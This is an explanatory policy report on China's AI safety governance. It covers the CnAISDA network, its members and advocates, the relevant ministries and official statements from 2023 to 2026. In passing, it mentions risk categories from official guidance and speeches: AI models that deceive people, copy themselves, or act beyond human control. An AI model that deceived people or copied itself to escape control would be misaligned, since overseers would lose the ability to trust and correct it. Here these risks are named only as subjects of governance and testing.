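# Why China Has No Stand-Alone AI Safety Institute, and Who Does Its Technical Safety Work

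## What an AI safety institute is, and what China has instead

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies advanced AI and tests it for risks. Many governments, including those of Britain, the United States and Japan, now have one. China has no stand-alone institute, meaning a national body with its own staff, budget and mandate. Instead, it has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing universities, research institutes and ministry think tanks that debuted publicly in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris. Whether CnAISDA counts as an AI safety institute depends on the definition.

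Observers have disagreed from the start about whether CnAISDA is China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The Paris summit's official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* from Stanford's DigiChina project. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* rejected the comparison, arguing that a loose network with no secretariat is hardly an organisation. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (Tsinghua AIIG), which belongs to CnAISDA through its university, calls it a "collaborative network". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the Chinese name also means "network", not "association".

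### The three functions of an institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) bases its definition of an AI safety institute on a comparison of the British, American and Japanese institutes. It found that all three are technical bodies inside government, are responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and have no regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and publish advice, but it cannot order a company to withdraw it.

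Araujo and colleagues sort the work into research, standards and cooperation. Most of the research involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2024, for instance, the British institute (UK AISI) reported tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone might misuse, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control. Work on standards turns tests and good practice into procedures that others can follow. For example, the American institute's draft guidelines of July 2024 on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models cover how a developer should set risk thresholds and keep a model from being stolen.

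Safety institutes cooperate mostly with their counterparts in other countries. In 2026 an international network of these institutes completed joint guidance on how to run evaluations and make their results comparable, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none from China.

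Few institutes fit the scheme exactly. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The EU's AI Office has regulatory functions and does almost no research, yet it represents the EU wherever safety institutes meet (Elmgren and Guest, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, November 2024). A network of organisations can still qualify, since Canada, France and India also spread the role over several existing organisations (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

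China divides the three functions among several institutions. A few months before CnAISDA appeared, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* searched open sources for government-linked bodies that did the same work as the British and American institutes. For research and evaluations, it recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab). For cooperation, it recommended Tsinghua's governance institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). All four now belong to CnAISDA, directly or through a parent university. For standards, it recommended TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and most of its AI safety standards. TC260 is not a member of CnAISDA.

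CnAISDA itself mainly performs the third function. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it represented China abroad, did not test models itself, and had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. It qualifies as an AI safety institute under a loose definition that covers any government-backed body representing its country on AI safety. It falls short of the stricter definition that Araujo and colleagues drew from the first three institutes, which centres on testing, because its member bodies do the testing and its own place in government is unclear.

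### Bletchley, November 2023

The idea of an AI safety institute originated in Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced systems. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, announced in November around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The summit dealt mainly with frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control.

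China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit and joined 28 other parties in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This may not prove much about Chinese intentions. As Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Chinese officials had another reason to attend, since they have often worried about being shut out of international rule-making. CnAISDA debuted fifteen months after the summit, by which time ten jurisdictions had launched institutes.

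### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" where there is an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) drew this distinction when the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The change caused some alarm among English speakers, but in Chinese both names would use the same word.

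The ambiguity of *anquan* is a practical problem for anyone reading Chinese policy. Sheehan explains that the word can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad, to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to content security, which means keeping AI output within China's legal and political limits on speech. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they sometimes use both in the same text. For example, the English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* has "safety" in its title and "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles.

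The difference matters most when a rule requires an *anquan* evaluation. China's first regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, from 2021 and 2022, required providers to carry out such evaluations to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. Later technical guidance from TC260 was broader. According to Araujo and colleagues, the risks to test for included ethnic discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In the same document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but prescribed no specific measures against them.

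Critics see mainly censorship in China's approach to AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and cites standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025. This seems a fair description of the content rules, but not of everything called *anquan*. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the safety benchmark Chinese authorities began to build in 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Those are ordinary product failures rather than matters of censorship or catastrophic risk.

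The meaning of *anquan* is often clear from context. In July 2024, a policy document that the Communist Party's leadership issues roughly once every five years called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The clause followed food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on large threats to the public, while AI-generated content came up in a different section. From this placement, Sheehan concluded with confidence that the clause was not about content, but left open which of the remaining risks the leadership had in mind.

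### The ministries with a hand in AI

Several ministries and commissions share authority over AI in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing, gives the clearest account of how that authority is divided.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct authority over AI companies. It runs the filing and registration system through which generative AI services get clearance, and it requires security assessments from developers of large models. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why content security is so prominent in its rules.

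The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. It oversees two members of CnAISDA: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a think tank with little previous connection to AI safety.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has often represented China at AI safety summits. Its expert committee on AI governance made an early official statement of concern about control in 2021, when it issued ethical norms that include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

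The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, became involved more recently. It focuses mainly on data centres, investment and industrial planning, and is not primarily a technical agency. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the department that supported CnAISDA, but they could not confirm this. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation on AI, and one of its eight parts concerns safety governance, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity.

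The security ministries also claim authority over cybercrime, critical infrastructure and intelligence. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The party leadership had asked for a supervision system more than two years earlier, and Chen's wording suggests that much of it was still missing.

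Asia Society concludes that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk, because the people who can test models are not the officials with authority. It describes Washington similarly. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements and has no control over their release. Divided authority alone is therefore a poor explanation for why China has no such institute, since the United States created one despite it.

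### Who does the research, who pays and who supervises

Four kinds of institution do most of the public research on AI safety in China, and all four have ties to the state.

Universities are the largest source of technical safety work. Much of the work that Sheehan surveyed in 2024 came from research groups at leading universities and relatively little from the big AI companies, the reverse of the American pattern. Tsinghua and Peking University, the two universities in CnAISDA, are state universities under the Ministry of Education and draw on public funds and research grants. University presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities tend to stay in line with national ones. Academics also influence the government, because they fill its advisory bodies on AI and officials consult them on new policy.

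The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy, reports to China's cabinet, the State Council. It receives central government funding and runs its own research institutes. The most relevant one here is the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi, a prominent researcher on AI safety and ethics, is a professor.

Beijing and Shanghai also have newer laboratories backed by government, including the two cities. The largest are BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab. Safety is only part of their work. BAAI develops advanced AI, and Shanghai AI Lab exists primarily to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, according to IAPS. The smaller Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, works on safety full time and calls itself Beijing-AISI. It is a municipal institute, though its name resembles those of national institutes abroad.

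The ministry think tanks are closest to government. CAICT and CCID report to MIIT, provide it with research and technical services, and also work with industry. CAICT has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade group through which it can reach most of the companies whose models it tests. That role also gives CAICT a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

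How much money or staff time any of these institutions gives to safety is far harder to find out than who supervises it.

### The kinds of evidence

Official documents, such as party decisions, ministry notices and the network's founding text, show what formally exists and who endorsed it. They seldom show who made a decision or what it cost. Interviews are better evidence of motives, but people close to a new organisation have a stake in how it looks. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, and still could not determine CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government. Inventories of institutions, like the one from IAPS, show who does what, but they cover only public work and quickly go out of date.

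Published model tests are the most direct evidence of technical work, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the measurement science behind safety evaluations as relatively immature, in China and everywhere else. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round of tests. Companies that expect to do badly may not register, which would skew the results.

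Rules and voluntary pledges show what developers must do or have promised to do, but not whether they comply. Comparing countries can reveal what is peculiar to China, but the foreign institutes differ from one another and have changed their names and priorities since 2023. The record of cooperation abroad is mostly meetings and joint statements. Technical exchanges between governments may leave no public trace, so a thin record is only weak evidence that little took place.

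## What official documents establish about China's safety network

The main public sources are three sets of official texts from 2024 and 2025: a party decision, the founding papers of CnAISDA and a summary of a Politburo meeting. They establish that the party leadership wanted a system for supervising AI and that a network with government support represents China abroad, but none of them links the network to that system.

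### The Third Plenum decision, July 2024

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, issued the July 2024 decision that called for a system to supervise AI. The decision has 60 numbered items, and AI safety takes up half a sentence of item 51. In the official English translation, the Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Singer and colleagues translate this as "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so either "system" or "systems" is possible. In both translations, the word could equally mean a set of rules and procedures or an organisation.

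The Central Committee's decision promises specific laws in other areas, such as an environmental code and a law against transnational corruption, but for AI it gives no law, agency or date. Its final item requires the party to set timelines for the reforms and designate a competent department for each, so some department presumably received the AI task.

Later official writing clarifies the clause's purpose a little. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of large general-purpose models. That is much closer to frontier risk, but a provincial official's view doesn't establish what the Central Committee meant.

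The clause does not say that China would create an institute to test frontier models, although many observers took it as a hint of one, according to AI Frontiers. CnAISDA appeared seven months later, and AI Frontiers describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

### The launch in Paris, February 2025

CnAISDA's website was online before its launch event. When DigiChina described the site on 6 February 2025, it was only in English and many of its links did not work. It listed ten experts but no director, and gave the network's eight members as Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT, CCID, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

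The launch followed on 11 February, as an official side event of the Paris summit. The organisers' account, Tsinghua AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports that more than 60 specialists attended and more than 140,000 people watched online. The speakers included a vice president of CAICT and the director of an industry ministry laboratory that evaluates AI systems. The account lists no minister or vice minister among the distinguished guests, whereas China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley.

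Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua AIIG and an adviser to the State Council, chaired the event. He presented CnAISDA as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2023 statement of China's position on international AI rules. He also described it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in talks with foreign institutes. The account of his remarks contains nothing about the Third Plenum or supervising Chinese companies. So from the start, the people who ran CnAISDA tied it to a foreign policy document rather than the domestic one that had raised expectations of an institute.

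The membership has stayed stable since. Tsinghua AIIG named the same eight institutions in July 2026. It introduced that list with "including" and ended its 2025 list with "etc.", so other organisations may take part without being named.

### The founding initiative

At the launch CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. Its proposals are as follows:

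1. The United Nations should be the central platform for consultation on AI governance, while AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. The international community should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous models.
2. Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
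3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines (limits that nobody should cross), with early warning for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Countries should also invest more in safety research.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share more information about safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. Governments should support international safety research networks and set up expert panels to identify and assess global AI risks.
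6. Countries that lead in AI should help others to build up their own capacity, for example with platforms for safety testing.

The initiative is far more explicit about frontier risk than the Third Plenum decision, but every point concerns what countries should do together. It does not commit the eight members to test any model or publish any result, and it contains no specific requests for Chinese developers.

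The English and Chinese versions also differ in places. Both call for early warning in the third point, but only the English mentions "thresholds", which implies a line that a model could be measured against. The fifth point is stronger in Chinese, where the expert group would deal with testing as well as risk identification. In the preamble, the English refers to other countries' "national AI safety institutes and associations", while the Chinese refers to research institutes and research *networks*. The Chinese wording suggests that a network, such as CnAISDA, is one of the normal forms for such a body. This was true by February 2025, as the Canadian, French and Indian examples show.

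The initiative's first point, which calls for the ability to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", is in tension with the practice of many leading Chinese developers, who release their models openly. The Chinese wording refers to the models' distribution, and once a model's files are public, nobody can recall them. In the same week, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's most prominent advocate, defended open release, arguing that it helps people find and fix safety flaws (Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*). The two positions are compatible if no open model is dangerous, but the initiative does not explain how anyone would decide that.

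### Name, address and legal status

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English name puts safety first and drops "research". Singer and colleagues suggest that the word order may be deliberate, emphasising safety to foreigners and development to a domestic audience.

The English name varies too widely to give this plausible suggestion much support. Tsinghua AIIG used both word orders on a single page about the launch. It put development first again in *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), a March 2026 notice about a meeting with foreign researchers. Fu calls the body the "AI Safety and Development Network". An organisation that had chosen its English name carefully would probably use it more consistently. The pairing of the two words is easier to explain, since the balance between development and security is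 one of Xi Jinping's core messages, as DigiChina points out.

CnAISDA lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. Several of its best-known figures are also from Tsinghua, including Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Singer and colleagues thought the Tsinghua group might form a secretariat if CnAISDA ever created one.

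CnAISDA still had no budget or dedicated staff of its own in October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. DigiChina saw "no clear indication" that it was a formal government office. Tsinghua AIIG's 2025 and 2026 accounts describe the member institutions as the founders and cite no law, decree or ministry order. Without such a text, CnAISDA has no visible authority to make a company hand over a model for testing. The British and American institutes also lack that power, but each is part of a government department, and nothing in these documents shows that CnAISDA is.

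### What "government support" means

On 10 February 2025, the day before the launch, Fu spoke at a forum in Paris hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. When asked why China had not established an AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up a network "with government support" that was equivalent to other countries' institutes, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which she leads at Tsinghua. She made the same claim two days later in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*.

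Fu's career gives her word weight, but she no longer holds government office, and Singer and colleagues noted that the CnAISDA website did not mention her. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation-driven development at the state planning agency (NDRC), publicly affirmed that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) by a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, calls this the first such confirmation by an official.

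The support is real, but nobody has explained what it consists of. It might be money, permission to use the country's name, or the authority to reach agreements with foreign institutes. The network can hold meetings with permission alone, but it would need negotiating authority to commit China to joint tests. No official has named the ministry responsible, either. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC was the sponsor. Huo's appearance makes that somewhat more likely, but a conference speech by the head of one NDRC centre is weak evidence.

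The most informative claim is that CnAISDA represents the Chinese side in dialogue with foreign institutes. Tsinghua AIIG stated this in February 2025 and wrote much the same in July 2026. State-supervised institutions would be unlikely to claim for seventeen months that they spoke for China unless someone in government had agreed.

Fu also explained the choice of a network, saying it would allow everyone to participate and share knowledge in a country where many departments, institutions and companies already work on AI safety. This is how the founders wanted foreigners to understand the choice. It may also be why they made it, but a public explanation cannot show that, and none of the official texts records the discussions that led to the decision or the alternatives rejected.

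### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert gives a lecture and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, makes a speech. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, had been about AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary of Xi's speech, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), but the full text is not public.

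Most of Xinhua's summary is about chips, software, research, talent and the use of AI in industry. In the one paragraph on risk, Xi called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Earlier in the speech, he also asked for better arrangements for supervising AI. The risk paragraph is more specific than the Third Plenum's half sentence because it breaks supervision down into tasks. Monitoring would require people who can test new models as they appear. The summary does not mention who would do this, or refer to CnAISDA or any new institute.

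Singer and colleagues read the speech as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The wording is weak support for that, because the Third Plenum decision had used nearly the same terms for other dangers nine months earlier. It called for monitoring, early warning and risk control in biosafety, and for risk monitoring and early warning in national security generally. Xi seems to have applied the party's ordinary vocabulary for managing emergencies to a new subject. The lecturer that day, Zheng Nanning, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's eight members.

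At WAIC in July 2025, Zheng warned that once AI is in charge of its own training, its development could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning in April.

### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at WAIC, China's flagship AI conference, in July 2025. Concordia AI noted that no main session at WAIC had focused explicitly on safety before. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened the session, and the speakers included the heads of CAICT and CCID as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to warn about advanced AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, said that advanced AI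 could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His remark is more significant than most conference speeches because CAICT has a role in testing and policy.

The plenary also produced an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. CAICT and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had published the first version in December 2024, before CnAISDA's launch, and they ran the website for the new one. CnAISDA contributed the plenary and its name. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, so CnAISDA is no longer the only new Chinese venue for talks on AI with other countries.

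Smaller activities have followed. In March 2026, for example, CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, whose researchers presented work on international agreements about extreme AI risks and on ways to verify compliance.

On 18 July 2026, a year after the plenary, CnAISDA organised a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during WAIC. Tsinghua AIIG's unusually full account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

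Yao opened the workshop with Tsinghua's recent work on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and automating the evaluation of frontier models. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue Lan then spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating how developed an organisation's or system's safety capabilities are. Despite the workshop's title, Tsinghua AIIG's account includes no presentation on power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure.

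This programme was more technical than the one in Paris, where the speeches were mostly about governance, China's use of AI and the future of the technology. Tsinghua AIIG's description of CnAISDA's work was also broader than before and covered all three functions of a safety institute. It wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", promote safety standards and facilitate international dialogue.

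The technical work in the programme, however, came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, and three of the workshop's four co-hosts were Tsinghua centres. The account gives no sign that CnAISDA had run a test as a body or had its own researchers. It may have begun to coordinate its members' evaluations privately, but an organiser's report of an event is poor evidence of that. The report covers who attended and what they discussed, but not whether any developer changed a model as a result.

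### Official statements of late 2026

Two official statements from autumn 2026 deal with how China should supervise AI. Neither promises a national institute, at least in published accounts.

In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a risk control system in a magazine published by the internet regulator. He also proposed an "AI security supervision platform" to strengthen monitoring and give early warning, according to China Daily. He wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and specific laws on the research, development and use of AI.

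The platform is the nearest thing to a new body in either statement, and it covers two of the three tasks Xi listed in April 2025. But a platform can be a shared database or reporting system, and China Daily's summary does not indicate who would run it or whether it would test models. The dangers Chen described also differ from those in CnAISDA's initiative. He wrote about political rumours, espionage, data leaks, cyberattacks and military uses of AI. Cyberattacks overlap with frontier risk, but loss of human control does not appear in the summary. A body built around Chen's list would resemble a security service's monitoring centre more than the institutes in London or Washington.

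The second statement came from the NDRC on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To limit the burden on companies, the government would allow transition periods and set up industry-specific regulatory sandboxes, where companies could test new products under looser rules. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported these plans in some detail in an admiring commentary, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("Fitting China's AI with a 'safety valve'").

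Disclosure duties and life-cycle standards would create a good deal of technical work, including receiving incident reports, judging their severity and checking models against the standards. In Phoenix's account, Wang did not assign this work to CnAISDA, an existing ministry body or a new institute. The law that the NDRC wants to speed up could assign it, and would be the natural place to give a national institute the legal mandate that CnAISDA lacks.

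## Why China built a network, according to interviews and case studies

Official texts barely explain why China chose a network, so most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from interviews. The main source is the June 2025 case study by Singer and colleagues, who combined their interviews with Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct how CnAISDA came about.

Interviews can reveal things that seldom reach a document, such as rival bids and personal ambitions. But Singer and colleagues do not name the people they interviewed, and their main text never ties a claim to a particular interview, so readers cannot tell whether an explanation came from an official, a professor or the researchers' own reasoning. They also tell the story mostly from the advocates' side, and call the launch "a significant victory" for them. If anyone in government argued against a stand-alone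 institute, the study does not include their arguments.

Much of the English-language writing on the subject also comes from the same few people. Elmgren and Guest wrote the IAPS inventory and an article on the missing institute in late 2024, then wrote the Carnegie study and the AI Frontiers article with Singer. Agreement among these four texts is therefore little more evidence than one informed opinion. DigiChina, Geopolitechs and Asia Society provide separate views, though Asia Society's description of CnAISDA relies partly on the Carnegie study.

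### The contest of 2024

Singer and colleagues found no sign before June 2024 that China planned its own institute. That month, during a panel on AI safety at BAAI's conference, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea in an exchange with the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. Elmgren and Guest report that in July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join those abroad. The Third Plenum's half sentence on AI supervision, published the same month, raised hopes further.

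Two cities acted before the national government did. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that bureaus of the Shanghai government set up an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July as a partnership between a research centre at Shanghai AI Lab and a local body that tests and certifies information security. Beijing followed on 3 September with Beijing-AISI, led by Zeng Yi. Its deputy director, Wei Kai, also headed CAICT's AI research institute, which gave Beijing-AISI a link to the industry ministry.

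Elmgren and Guest thought both city bodies wanted promotion to the national level. The Beijing institute hosted a meeting with its British counterpart in October. Other groups also seemed to be seeking national status, and some put up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. DigiChina traced one site to September 2024. The site used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted, but listed no people or organisations.

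Also in September, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal English translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Zeng may have been previewing a plan the government had already settled, or making another bid under a name that others later adopted. The second reading fits later events slightly better, because the eventual network had its address at Tsinghua and did not include Zeng's institute. Either way, the name and the idea of a network existed five months before the launch. France and India announced their own networks only in January 2025, so China is unlikely to have copied the idea from them.

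Months passed without public news of the body, while Chinese institutions seemed to be debating its form, leadership and membership. In November 2024 the foreign institutes held their first network meeting in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member of the network.

When CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025, neither city body was among its eight members, but the main contestants all had a role. Shanghai AI Lab was a member, and the CnAISDA website listed Zeng, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Wei, from CAICT, as leading figures, according to AI Frontiers.

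### Four advocates and their access to government

Singer and colleagues describe the people behind CnAISDA as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who invest their time and reputation in getting a government to adopt an idea. They profile four of them.

Andrew Yao contributed scientific standing. Xi Jinping has praised Yao's work in a public letter, and graduates of Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua lead some of China's best-known AI start-ups. Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

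Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, is closer to policymaking. He chaired the expert committee that published China's 2021 norms on keeping AI under human control. He also led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, which is a natural argument for a body that works with foreigners.

Fu Ying brought diplomatic experience. She led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, and her centre at Tsinghua has held long-running unofficial talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng Yi had the closest ties to the United Nations. He served on its high-level advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council on the possibility of human extinction from advanced AI. In China, he sits on a national committee for AI governance.

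All four have academic posts, three of them at Tsinghua. This is less unusual in China than it might be elsewhere, because ministries often lack specialists and turn to professors for ideas. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry represents China in talks on AI but depends heavily on outside experts, including Xue's institute, where Fu is honorary dean. People who explain foreign safety institutes to a ministry are well placed to suggest a Chinese one. They can also meet foreign scientists without committing the government to anything.

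Professors can bring together their own institutions and those of their colleagues, but they cannot give themselves a budget or power over companies. CnAISDA looks much like something its advocates could assemble without the government creating anything. That could explain much of its form, though the government still had to decide how much to add.

### Rivalry among the candidates

Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the government avoid choosing one of the competing institutions over the others. The 2024 contest supports this. The network includes institutions from both cities, and each stays independent while gaining prestige from the shared name.

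Rivalry among existing institutions can explain why China did not promote Beijing-AISI or CAICT to national status, but not why it didn't follow Britain in creating a new institution. It also doesn't explain the lack of staff, because a neutral secretariat would have favoured nobody. And Tsinghua came fairly close to winning the rivalry, since it has the contact address and most of the public figures.

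Chinese authorities can choose a leader when they want one. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. AI Safety in China lists the four vice-chairs as Wei Kai of CAICT and one representative each from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security evaluation centre. Less was at stake than with a national institute, and TC260 took some care in dividing the other seats.

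If rivalry is the main obstacle, a national institute should become easier to create as one candidate pulls ahead. Shanghai AI Lab currently seems the most likely to do so. If its lead grows and China still doesn't create an institute, the main obstacle is probably something other than rivalry.

### A voice abroad

Singer and colleagues think that the advocates sincerely fear catastrophic risks, but that the government probably gave its backing mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

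Chinese representatives attended the 2024 summit in Seoul but did not sign its statement on building a network of safety institutes. Before CnAISDA appeared, Elmgren and Guest wrote that China had a weaker claim to a seat in that network without an institute, but that creating one risked the embarrassment of copying a Western model and then not being invited. They noted that even Japan's institute has an official name consisting of English words in Japanese script. CnAISDA looked less like an imitation because it was a network and had "development" in its name.

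In July 2026 the government launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing ceremony, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, none of which belongs to the network of foreign safety institutes. So the new organisation does not replace CnAISDA, which addresses a more technical audience. But the effort the government put into it suggests that the government could give CnAISDA more resources and has chosen not to.

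A stand-alone institute would probably have represented China better abroad, though. Elmgren and Guest argued that foreign partners need to know which Chinese body is authoritative, and that a single body could have a standard procedure for taking questions to the leadership. The wish for representation therefore explains why a Chinese body appeared, and why in Paris, but it explains the choice of a network only if Beijing wanted representation without committing much to it.

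It would make little sense for China to build an expensive institute to join the network of AI safety institutes, which was expected to refuse it. Geopolitechs, whose author attended events at the Paris summit, reports that in the Chinese delegation's view, Washington had long tried to isolate China in AI governance. Geopolitechs itself describes the network as a Western effort, excluding China, to standardise model testing.

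An offer of serious joint testing would test this explanation. If CnAISDA then received staff for that work, representation was probably the main purpose. If it began testing Chinese models without a foreign partner, the government must also have had domestic reasons.

### Capable bodies that already existed

The IAPS inventory *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives some support to Fu's public explanation that China already had many institutions working on AI safety. In October 2024, it listed CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI as working on all three functions of a safety institute.

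However, a national institute can exist alongside capable bodies elsewhere in government. According to Asia Society, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. The American institute, announced five months before those tests began, continued its own work.

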